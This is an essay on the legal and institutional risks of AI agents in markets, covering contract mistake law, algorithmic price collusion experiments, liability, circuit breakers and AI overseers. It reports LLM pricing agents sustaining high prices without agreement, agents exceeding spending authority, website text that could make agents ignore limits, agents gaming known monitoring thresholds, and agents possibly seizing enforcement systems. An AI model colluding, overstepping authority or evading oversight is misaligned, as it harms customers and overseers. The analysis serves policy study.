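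Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few real orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

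Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms described filled orders as irreversible, so Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who realises this cannot hold him to it. But nobody at B2C2 and none of the customers knew about these trades until they were over.

The majority held that when a program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, courts should look at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the formation of the contract. Maxime Boonen had written B2C2's software, so the judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his 10-bitcoin price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running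 and protect his firm in unexpected conditions. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave this little weight because he sent it after the contracts had formed. Lord Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, and Boonen's email had already shown this.

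### Programs that learn

The majority inferred what the programmer wanted from what the program did, which works only if the programmer chose that behaviour. Suppose a firm tells an agent to buy underpriced goods, and the agent learns to search for prices with misplaced decimal points. The programmer never thought of this, so under the majority's test the firm could probably keep the bargains. A manager who found out and let the agent continue would have the necessary knowledge, which gives managers a reason not to check what the agent is doing.

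The test also favours firms that use agents over the people who deal with them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A customer who talks such an agent into an absurd price knows what he is doing, so the shop can argue that he exploited a mistake. If the agent exploits a customer's mistake, the customer may not be able to make the same argument, because there may be nobody at the shop who knew.

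Lord Mance's test works in both cases because it does not depend on what happened beforehand in anyone's mind or in any machine. But it would make traders less sure that a strange trade will stand. The majority did not settle the question for learning systems. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### High prices without an agreement

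Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but lets each of them watch the others and decide alone to keep prices high. This has been tolerable partly because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking to one another. If software can do this easily, the law's focus on agreement no longer suits the markets it governs.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. In their simulated market, scaled to familiar amounts, each unit costs its seller $1. If both sellers charge the competitive price of $1.47, each earns about $22.30 a round. If both charge $1.92, as a monopolist would, each earns $33.70. A seller that undercuts its rival by charging $1.66 earns $41.20 for one round. But if the rival then returns to $1.47 for good, the undercutter gains $7.50 once and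 loses $11.40 in every later round. Calvano's programs learned a milder version of this punishment, cutting prices for several rounds after a rival did and then gradually raising them.

Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, so it was doubtful that real firms would use them. Language models don't need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds in each run. They did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate.

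When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the average price was $1.69, about 15% above the competitive level. When they instead restated the goal of profit, prices were even higher and profits came close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers reran this version with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive level.

The agents wrote themselves notes between rounds, and some of these mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the notes mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices. This is good evidence that such notes raise prices, but it is of little use to a prosecutor, because the instructions contain only ordinary business advice. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in May that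 "'The model did it' is not compliance". That pressures firms to understand their software, but it doesn't make high prices illegal when nobody agreed to them.

### AI traders that hold back

Something similar can happen in financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two Q-learning traders who both know what an asset is worth. Trading heavily on that knowledge moves the price and reduces the profit for both. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and the traders took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. By then, they traded less and earned more than competitors would.

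In markets with little random trading and enough investors who ignore news about the asset's value, the traders punished each other much as Calvano's sellers did. When the price moved so far that someone had probably traded heavily, both traded heavily for a while.

In noisier markets the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which made the effects of bad luck last longer than those of good luck. Suppose a program values bold trading at $10 and timid trading at $8, and has a learning rate of 0.1. An unlucky bold trade that loses $40 cuts the estimate for bold trading to $5. The program then switches to timid trading and may never correct the estimate. A lucky bold trade that gains $60 raises the estimate to $15, but the program keeps trading boldly, and later results bring the estimate back down.

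Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. He has a point about the word "collusion", especially where trading programs are too cautious because of a learning error and no threats are involved. But other investors lose either way, and a ban on agreements could not deter a learning error. A rule about how the programs are designed might do more. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that prices move towards the competitive level if programs have to keep trying alternatives.

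### How much depends on the set-up

Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings, and most pricing experiments also use matched sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two matched, patient agents | 22% |
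| One patient agent, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three matched agents | 36% |
| Four matched agents | 11% |
| Five matched agents | 3% |

High prices mostly disappear in a market with five sellers, or when sellers use different kinds of software. Using models of different sizes doesn't bring prices down, because the smaller model follows the larger one's lead. The effect of patience is less clear. When Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer early profits, the average price hardly changed.

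Many real markets have only two or three nearby sellers, and they may buy the same pricing software. The best field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The study found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in the stations' pricing, so the evidence is indirect, but it fits the experiments with matched agents.

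New state laws deal mainly with shared software. Since January 2026, California has banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices that such an algorithm recommends. New York bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that pools several landlords' data. Neither law clearly covers two shops that separately tell their own agents to maximise profit.

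### Ten seconds for each approval

Another approach is to require a human decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has delayed the duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but not trading shares or moving a customer's savings. In April, the US banking agencies revised their guidance on managing the risks of models and left out AI agents, according to Better Markets.

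Having people review every action an agent takes would require a lot of labour. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action gets through 2,880 in eight hours without a break, so approving Robinhood's nearly 30 million daily agent transactions would take more than 10,000 reviewers. At a minute each, it would take about 62,500. If customers instead approved their own agents' transactions, about 200 a day each, they would each spend 33 minutes a day doing so at ten seconds per transaction.

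People are also poor at catching rare errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Wrong suggestions from a machine can also mislead people. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when its suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

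If one agent action in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action sees about three errors a day and, at Wolfe's 30% miss rate, misses about one of them. The real miss rate is probably higher, because Wolfe's volunteers knew what they were looking for, while a bad trade may look normal to anyone who hasn't read the customer's instructions.

Human approval can still be worthwhile for a few large or irreversible actions, but for routine ones it mainly provides someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

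### Proposals for assigning responsibility

Under strict liability, the firm that deploys an agent would pay for the harm it causes, however careful the firm had been. Suppose an agent earns its firm $50 a day and, even with every reasonable precaution, costs other people an average of $80 a day. A firm that takes those precautions owes nothing under negligence law and will keep running the agent, but under strict liability it would lose an average of $30 a day and stop. Better Markets predicts that courts will adopt something close to strict liability, especially after a major failure.

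In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if firms had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. The agent's authority would be machine-readable, and software would check each act against it. For instance, a customer might let an agent spend up to $500 at three named shops until Friday. A computer can enforce those limits in milliseconds, and revoking the authority would end the agent's power to act.

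This would help most with attribution, since an injured customer would know whom to sue. It would help less with poor judgement, because an agent can still make a bad purchase for $499. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some participants would remain outside the system and list testing it in practice among the open questions.

Legal personhood would go further and let an agent itself own assets, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying such a status for the most sophisticated robots. Courts would then have a defendant, but it might have no money. A firm could put its riskiest activities in an agent that owns only $100 and avoid paying for the damage. Companies can already misuse limited liability this way, but they have directors whom a court can question or disqualify.

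### The case that existing law is enough

Courts have so far had little trouble holding firms responsible for their software. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. A US court let families sue the insurer UnitedHealth over claims that it had denied care using a model it knew to be unreliable. In Mobley v Workday, another US court let a claim go ahead that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent.

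People may be responsible for what their AI systems do even without the law of agency, which makes people answerable for those who act on their behalf. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, argues that an AI system lacks the capacity to be an agent in the legal sense. If that makes it a tool, its user is responsible for what it does. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

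An agent's unpredictability does not necessarily defeat a negligence claim, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Blycha and colleagues point out that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make further incidents foreseeable. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case may help establish how much care a developer owes.

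These arguments are convincing when one firm's agent harms an identifiable customer. They are weaker when a thousand firms' agents sell at once, because each firm can say that prices would have fallen even if its own agent had not sold. Strict liability would not solve that problem. The EU's new directive on defective products, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including software that keeps learning after its sale. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose agent loses her savings would have to rely on contract or negligence.

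## Safeguards proposed for machine-speed agents

Lawsuits can at best compensate people after agents have harmed them. Several research groups have proposed ways to stop the harm while it is still small, mostly by restoring the delay, effort or variety that institutions used to get automatically from people.

### Restoring time, cost and variety

The simplest way to give institutions time to respond is to make agents wait. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, suggests a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. Its example is shopping agents in a market such as energy supply. One supplier cuts its price slightly and many agents switch to it. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the surge, so the agents all move to the next supplier.

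A delay gives suppliers and regulators more time to respond. But if every agent waits exactly one day, the new customers still arrive all at once. If the waits vary at random from one to ten days, 100,000 new customers arrive at about 10,000 a day, and the supplier can adjust its price after the first 10,000.

Fees restore cost. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, suggest tiny taxes on dealings between agents. At one cent a message, an agent that contacts 50 shops about a fridge pays 50 cents, while one that sends a million messages to wear down a seller pays $10,000. They would also make agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and forfeit it for malicious or negligent behaviour. A deposit deters cheating if

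chance of detection × deposit > gain from cheating

If an agent can gain $500 by cheating and overseers catch one cheat in four, a deposit forfeited when cheating is caught must exceed $2,000 to deter cheating. Deposits of that size could exclude small firms with honest agents.

The case for variety comes partly from Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a theoretical work by two Federal Reserve economists giving their own views. Suppose each harmful event sets off an average of η further ones. A single event then leads to a total of

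1 / (1 − η)

This has the same form as Kohli's formula for forced selling, and when η reaches 1 the chain may never end. In their model, splitting the agents into m isolated groups of equal size divides η by m. If η is 1.5, splitting them into two groups lowers η to 0.75 and the expected total to four events.

Splitting agents into groups does not help if every group runs on the same model and a bad update reaches them all at once. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding agents does not dilute this risk, so they want to limit dependence on any one model. But in Kohli's simulated market, varying agents' risk limits did more to stop them from selling together than using many model providers did. Which kind of variety helps depends on what the agents would otherwise have in common.

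### A circuit breaker for agents

The circuit breaker in *Distributional AGI Safety* is meant for a market where agents trade services with one another. The market is partly sealed off from the open internet and the ordinary financial system. Each agent has a cryptographic identifier tied to a verified legal owner, so the operator knows whose agent it is slowing down.

The circuit breaker monitors volatility and other signs of risk across the market. Tomašev and colleagues give three more specific measurements: how quickly transactions between agents are increasing, whether one group of agents is taking over an unusual share of resources, and how fast agents are creating new tools. The breaker acts when a measurement crosses a threshold, but Tomašev and colleagues don't propose numerical values.

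The system responds locally first. It can automatically raise transaction costs for unusually fast agents, or for one part of the market, and limit how many requests agents can send. The most drastic step is to pause all non-essential agent activity. In a market for concert tickets, for example, the fee per offer might rise from a tenth of a cent to one cent when offers triple. If offers keep rising, the system might limit each agent to one per second. It would pause all non-essential activity only if the trouble spread beyond tickets.

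A halt automatically triggers an analysis of the problem. Full activity resumes once the analysts have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Stock exchanges, by contrast, reopen after a fixed time, whether or not anyone understands what happened. Waiting for a diagnosis reduces the risk of restarting a faulty system, but a full explanation can take months, as it did after the 2010 flash crash, so the proposal is practical only if a rough classification is enough to resume activity.

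Tomašev and colleagues also want the thresholds to change and to stay secret, because capable agents would learn to keep their activity just below a known limit. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect. But owners cannot check whether an operator applied a secret rule fairly. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents, might take control of the enforcement system. A secret threshold would make such abuse harder to spot.

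### Overseers that work at the agents' speed

Automated overseers speed up the institution rather than slowing down the agents. The same DeepMind team described a three-layer version a few months earlier in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). In the first layer, AI overseers watch transactions as they happen, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider danger. In the second, automated systems can temporarily freeze an account or transaction while they collect the relevant records. In the third, human experts review only the most complex, unusual or serious cases.

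This could make human review practical. Suppose the first layer flags one in 1,000 of Robinhood's nearly 30 million daily agent transactions, and the second layer resolves 99% of those. People would then review 300 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, this would take 13 reviewers, compared with the more than 10,000 needed to check every transaction.

The saving depends on the first layer, the AI overseer, flagging the right transactions. Suppose one transaction in 1,000 is wrong and the overseer misses 5% of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agents', one in 20,000 of all transactions is an error that gets through. If the overseer shares the flaw behind half of the errors, it misses all of those and 5% of the rest, and the figure rises to about one in 1,900. Reid and colleagues warn that language models used as judges may make the same errors as the agents they assess, or agree with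 them too readily. An overseer built on a different model should do better, though different models also share some errors.

To keep human reviewers from being overloaded, Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each one. When cases exceed that limit, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Managers can also plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Together these measures tie the agents' speed to how much checking people can actually do.

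### What a fast limit saves

Suppose agents on a platform make 1,000 transactions a minute, and a fault causes 1% of them to do $50 of damage each. The damage is $500 a minute, so it reaches $15,000 if a person stops the agents after 30 minutes, but only $50 if an automatic limit stops them after six seconds.

The limit will also sometimes halt agents that are working properly. If a false halt lasts ten minutes and each delayed transaction costs its parties 10 cents, the halt costs $1,000. The limit saves $14,950 in a real incident, so it is worth having if it causes fewer than about 15 false halts per real incident.

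This is difficult at six seconds. A computer that checks every six seconds makes about 5.3 million checks a year. If there is one real incident a year, it can falsely halt on no more than about one check in 350,000. But only 100 transactions occur in six seconds, and some transactions are harmful even on a normal day. The table assumes that 0.1% of transactions are normally harmful, that these occur at random, and that the computer recognises each one immediately.

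| Rule | False halts | Average loss in a real incident |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops the agents after 30 minutes | none | $15,000 |
| Halt at 1 harmful transaction in 6 seconds | about one a minute | $80 |
| Halt at 5 harmful transactions in 6 seconds | one every two and a half years | $13,700 |
| Halt at 8 harmful transactions in a minute | five a year | $640 |

The most sensitive rule would keep the platform closed almost permanently. Raising the threshold to five within the six-second window makes false halts rare, but the computer takes an average of 27 minutes to act, hardly faster than the person. Counting over a minute works best. With one real incident a year, losses and false halts together cost about $6,000, well under half the cost of waiting for a person. A breaker therefore needs to count for long enough to distinguish a fault from bad luck, even when it could act sooner.

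### Agents from several organisations

An organisation that controls all the agents in a system can stop them itself, provided the stop also reaches any helpers they have started. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should automatically shut down its helpers, and that agents should expire after a set time in case the shutdown signal fails.

When agents belong to different organisations, no single owner can do this, so the framework calls for a shared agreement and shared technical systems. Before a deal becomes binding, both sides' agents would state its terms in a standard form. A clearance period would then give people time to cancel. Each organisation would keep signed records of what its agents did. The shared platform would monitor for patterns across all the organisations, and tiered breakers would slow or pause activity.

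One of the framework's examples shows why authority needs checking at every step. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates for several days. The company then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a clearance period would have given the company time to cancel.

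On the open internet there may be no shared agreement. An organisation can limit its own agents' spending and rate of actions, but it cannot stop anyone else's agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across platforms. No standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered one. PYMNTS reported in *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) that rival AI companies are working on common protocols for agents. These may help agents communicate, but they do not give anyone the authority to stop them.

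Limits on each agent also fail if one owner can create many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. At that ratio, a spending cap of $100 per agent would let the average owner spend $8,800. Tying agents to verified owners would solve this, and the technical standards exist. But Reid and colleagues say no widely trusted body issues credentials linking agents to their owners across the open internet.

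### Activity that is hard to measure or stop

Agents that shop, book travel and file complaints have no equivalent of a stock index, which sums up the market in one number that everyone accepts. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, and how closely their actions match. These are proposals for future research, and someone would still have to work out what level is dangerous, since a sudden doubling of purchases could be a fault or the start of the Christmas sales.

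Some services also cannot be stopped safely. Pausing an agent that buys concert tickets does little harm, but a hospital may need the supplies its agent is ordering. The DeepMind breaker exempts essential activity but includes no definition of it. Operators would have to decide beforehand what counts as essential, and owners would have an incentive to claim the exemption. For some services, a restricted mode would be safer than a full stop. The hospital's agent, for instance, could keep paying its regular suppliers the usual amounts while a person approved anything new.

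Nagaraj and Lee raise a more basic objection, that no amount of monitoring or intervention can reduce the risk of irreversible harm, and that only measures taken beforehand can, such as removing an agent's ability to perform the dangerous action. Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept such an action. That is reasonable for a single catastrophic act that takes a fraction of a second, but less so for the platform losing $500 a minute. Even if none of the payments can be reversed, a halt after one minute prevents most of the later ones.

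### Spending caps and identity checks in 2026

Spending caps are the simplest of these measures to use because they do not require distinguishing good transactions from bad ones. In October 2026 Walmart announced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Customers could approve every purchase or let an agent buy up to a limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, gives $50 and $100 as example limits and reports that the agent never receives the customer's card number. Walmart planned to introduce the profiles within a month.

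Businesses have similar tools. The financial technology companies Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate are giving agents corporate cards, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that the payments processor FIS Global has called for virtual cards that work only at approved merchants, up to a set amount and until a set date. Such limits are strongest when the payment system enforces them. If they are only part of the agent's instructions, malicious text on a website might cause the agent to ignore them.

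A cap limits the loss from each agent, but not from all of them together. If a million customers each set a cap of $100, a fault in a shared model could still cost them $100 million. An agent can also exceed its authority while staying under its cap. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of an agent that accepts a cheaper quote from one supplier after its company approved a renewal with another. In a survey PYMNTS cites, 57% of finance chiefs still rely on slower checks, requiring two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

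Identity schemes for agents are also in use, though each covers only its own network. Mastercard's Agent Pay reached Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop and the banks involved see that an agent made the purchase. In November Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents, which uses payment credentials to verify them, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Singapore's financial regulator has issued guidelines that will require banks to keep a register of their payment agents, but they don't take effect until October 2027.

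The case for all these measures rests more on reasoning than on results. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the safeguards they propose are not yet fully developed. In their earlier paper, they recommended starting with small supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university campus's energy grid. Caps will limit losses if the payment system enforces them, but that does not show how much money they save in practice or how many useful purchases they block.

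According to Cross, the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week. This is one of the few published figures, but judging the safeguard would also require knowing how many unauthorised agents get through and how many of the blocked agents were doing what their owners had asked.

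## Does competence selected in a human world misfire?

Nobody would need new safeguards for AI agents if the old ones kept working, and many of the old ones have good records. The case for discounting those records has four steps:

1. Institutions keep practices that have survived trial among people.
2. Those practices rely on conditions that nobody wrote down, such as the time it takes to fill in a form.
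3. Fast, numerous AI agents remove some of those conditions.
4. A good record among people is therefore weak evidence that a practice will work among agents.

A practice's success among people is weak evidence that it will work among AI agents. Suppose an institution could adopt any of 100 practices, of which 20 would work among both people and agents, 40 would work only among people, and 40 would not work at all. A practice chosen at random has a 20% chance of working among agents. A good record among people rules out the 40 useless ones, which raises the chance to 20 in 60, or 33%. Another century of success among people leaves it at 33%, because all 60 remaining practices would have succeeded.

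A trial under faster conditions is much more informative. If robust practices survive a machine-speed crisis 90% of the time and fragile ones 30% of the time, a practice that survives has a 60% chance of being robust. The US market-wide circuit breaker faced such a trial when it stopped trading on four days in March 2020, when software already did much of the trading. The argument therefore applies mainly to safeguards that have never faced such a trial.

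### Do good practices survive?

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets can select good practices even if nobody knows why they are good. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might take them for shrewd planners. If the petrol moves to another road, they stop and the travellers stranded on that other road set off again, though nobody has changed course.

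The economist Friedrich Hayek thought societies acquire many of their rules in a similar way. In *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, North (2005) summarises his view that trial and error separates behaviour that works from behaviour that fails. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter applied the idea to companies in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They compared a firm's routines to genes and stressed that staff often cannot fully explain the skills they use. This supports the second step of the argument, because people who cannot explain how a routine works are unlikely to know everything it relies on.

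Even very long survival can be luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the two players are tied again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, with heirs taking over, about a dozen would be.

Age still predicts survival in this game. A pair that has lasted ten years has about a 71% chance of lasting another ten, compared with 30% for a pair that has lasted one year, because the older pair probably has a bigger lead to lose. But this holds only while the coins stay the same. If someone swapped in coins that favoured the player who was behind, a pair's age would be a poor guide to its survival.

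Bad practices can also last. Douglass North, an economic historian, wrote in *Institutions* (1991) that most economies in history failed to produce rules that led to sustained growth. One of his examples is the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, a form of trade thousands of years old. Nobody there publishes prices, weights and measures are only partly standardised, and traders make money by knowing more than the people they deal with. A trader who has spent years learning to haggle gains little from a price list. North wrote elsewhere that if piracy pays best, organisations will invest in becoming better at it.

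A practice that has survived suits whoever is able to keep it going, who may not be the people it is supposed to protect. Depositors' inertia, for example, helps keep banks stable, but it also saves the banks billions of dollars a year in interest. When agents end a practice like this, some of what they remove was not worth keeping.

Many safeguards were deliberately designed rather than evolved. Congress created the FDIC in 1933 after thousands of banks had failed, and exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Designers sometimes record their assumptions. The main bank liquidity rule uses 30 days as an explicit estimate of how long a response takes, which anyone can now compare with the two-day run on Silicon Valley Bank. This weakens the second step, since a written assumption is easier to check and revise.

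Designed rules still need trials, but trials of emergency measures are rare. From their introduction in 1988 until the end of March 2020, US market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on only five days. Alchian pointed out that trial and error works only if people can compare the results of different attempts, and that a changing environment prevents this comparison. An exchange that adjusts a rule after one crisis may face quite different trading software in the next, and would then not know whether the adjustment helped.

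The missing conditions might be restored. Hadfield and Koh write that market institutions were "built by and for human agents", and give legal identity as an example of what people take for granted. Courts and credit agencies could not work without knowing who people are. But states had to create systems of identity, and China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population partly to collect taxes. Governments could create similar systems for agents, though it would take time.

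### Too slow, overloaded or harmful

Old safeguards can fail among agents in three ways, and the remedies differ:

| What happens | Examples |
|---|---|
| The safeguard acts too late | The FDIC had hours instead of weeks to find a buyer for Silicon Valley Bank. Monthly patching leaves computers open to attacks that begin within days. |
| It receives more cases than it can handle | Reports written with chatbots swamped curl's paid bug scheme. US federal lawsuits without lawyers have nearly doubled, though the courts have kept up so far. |
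| It works as intended and makes matters worse | Trading firms' automatic pauses removed buyers from the market in 2010. China's 2016 breaker added to volatility. |

A safeguard misfires in the strict sense only if there would have been less harm without it. Silicon Valley Bank would have collapsed at least as fast if the FDIC had never prepared for weekend closures, so that safeguard was late but did no harm.

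The right remedy for a failed safeguard depends on how it failed, because speeding up one that misfires can increase the harm. A faster FDIC could find buyers for failed banks sooner, and a court with more clerks could decide more cases, but a trading firm with a quicker automatic pause would stop buying even earlier in a crash.

Strict misfires are also the hardest failures to prove. The pauses of 2010 may not qualify, because they protected firms from trading on prices that might have been wrong, and some firms might have gone bankrupt without the pauses. China's circuit breaker misfired, but no AI agents were involved. In Kohli's simulated market, agents with similar risk limits sold together and deepened the fall. These cases show that misfires happen and that agents could cause them, but not that agents are already causing them in real institutions.

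Some protections fit none of the three descriptions because nobody operates them. Depositors' inertia and the obscurity of paper records stop protecting anyone once moving money or searching records takes no effort, even though neither can be late or overloaded.

### Why sensible responses combine badly

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation of strict misfires in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interaction. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no easy way to pause. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the operators did not foresee. A nuclear power station has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to correct a mistake in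 one department.

At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators saw a high water level in one tank and reduced the flow, because they had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. The rule was sound in normal operation, but following it while the valve was open helped melt about half of the reactor's core.

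A market can fail even when nobody misreads a dial. Suppose ten firms are ready to buy, and a wave of selling lowers the price by 30% divided by the number of firms still buying. With all ten active, the price falls 3%. If one firm's software pauses at that point, nine remain and the fall deepens to 3.3%, so a regulator examining that firm would find the pause almost harmless. But if all ten pause at 3%, there are no buyers at any price. Inspecting firms one at a time would miss this problem because it appears only when they share a trigger.

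According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, Victor Galaz and Jon Pierre compare very fast algorithms to an overactive gland, which harms other organs rather than itself. The comparison fits the firms of 2010, whose systems mostly did what their owners wanted.

AI agents could increase both of Perrow's properties, tight coupling and complexity. They shorten the time between steps, and they connect services that people used to keep apart, as when one assistant reads the news, moves savings and places orders. Perrow argued that systems with both properties pose a dilemma for whoever runs them, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires fixed responses that everyone carries out at once. A circuit breaker is a fixed response, so it works best in crises that its designers foresaw.

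Perrow's theory is difficult to test, because almost any accident looks complex and tightly coupled afterwards. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts found that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, ran hazardous and tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. The researchers credited constant training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small errors. But those organisations could train their own staff, while an exchange or a payment network has to deal with agents that belong to thousands of strangers.

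### When AI agents do the shopping

Competition between sellers has worked well among people, provided that buyers compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how it works when AI agents represent both buyers and sellers, using a simulated market built largely by researchers at Microsoft. Customers' agents could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the customers and businesses were invented, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

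They scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

gain = value of having the need met − price paid

A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items the customer wanted if the business met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If a meal costs $15 on average, a customer who pays $12 for it gains $18 if the restaurant meets all her requirements, but loses $12 if it lacks the parking she asked for.

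When the software gave agents the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models brought customers' total gain close to the maximum. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut the total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

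Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most conditions. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the split was still 60% to 13%. The leading models showed little preference for businesses near the top of the search results, so the bias came from the order in which offers arrived.

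Taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, so those percentages do not measure what customers lost. The losses from longer search results are better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the two are connected because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first and accept it.

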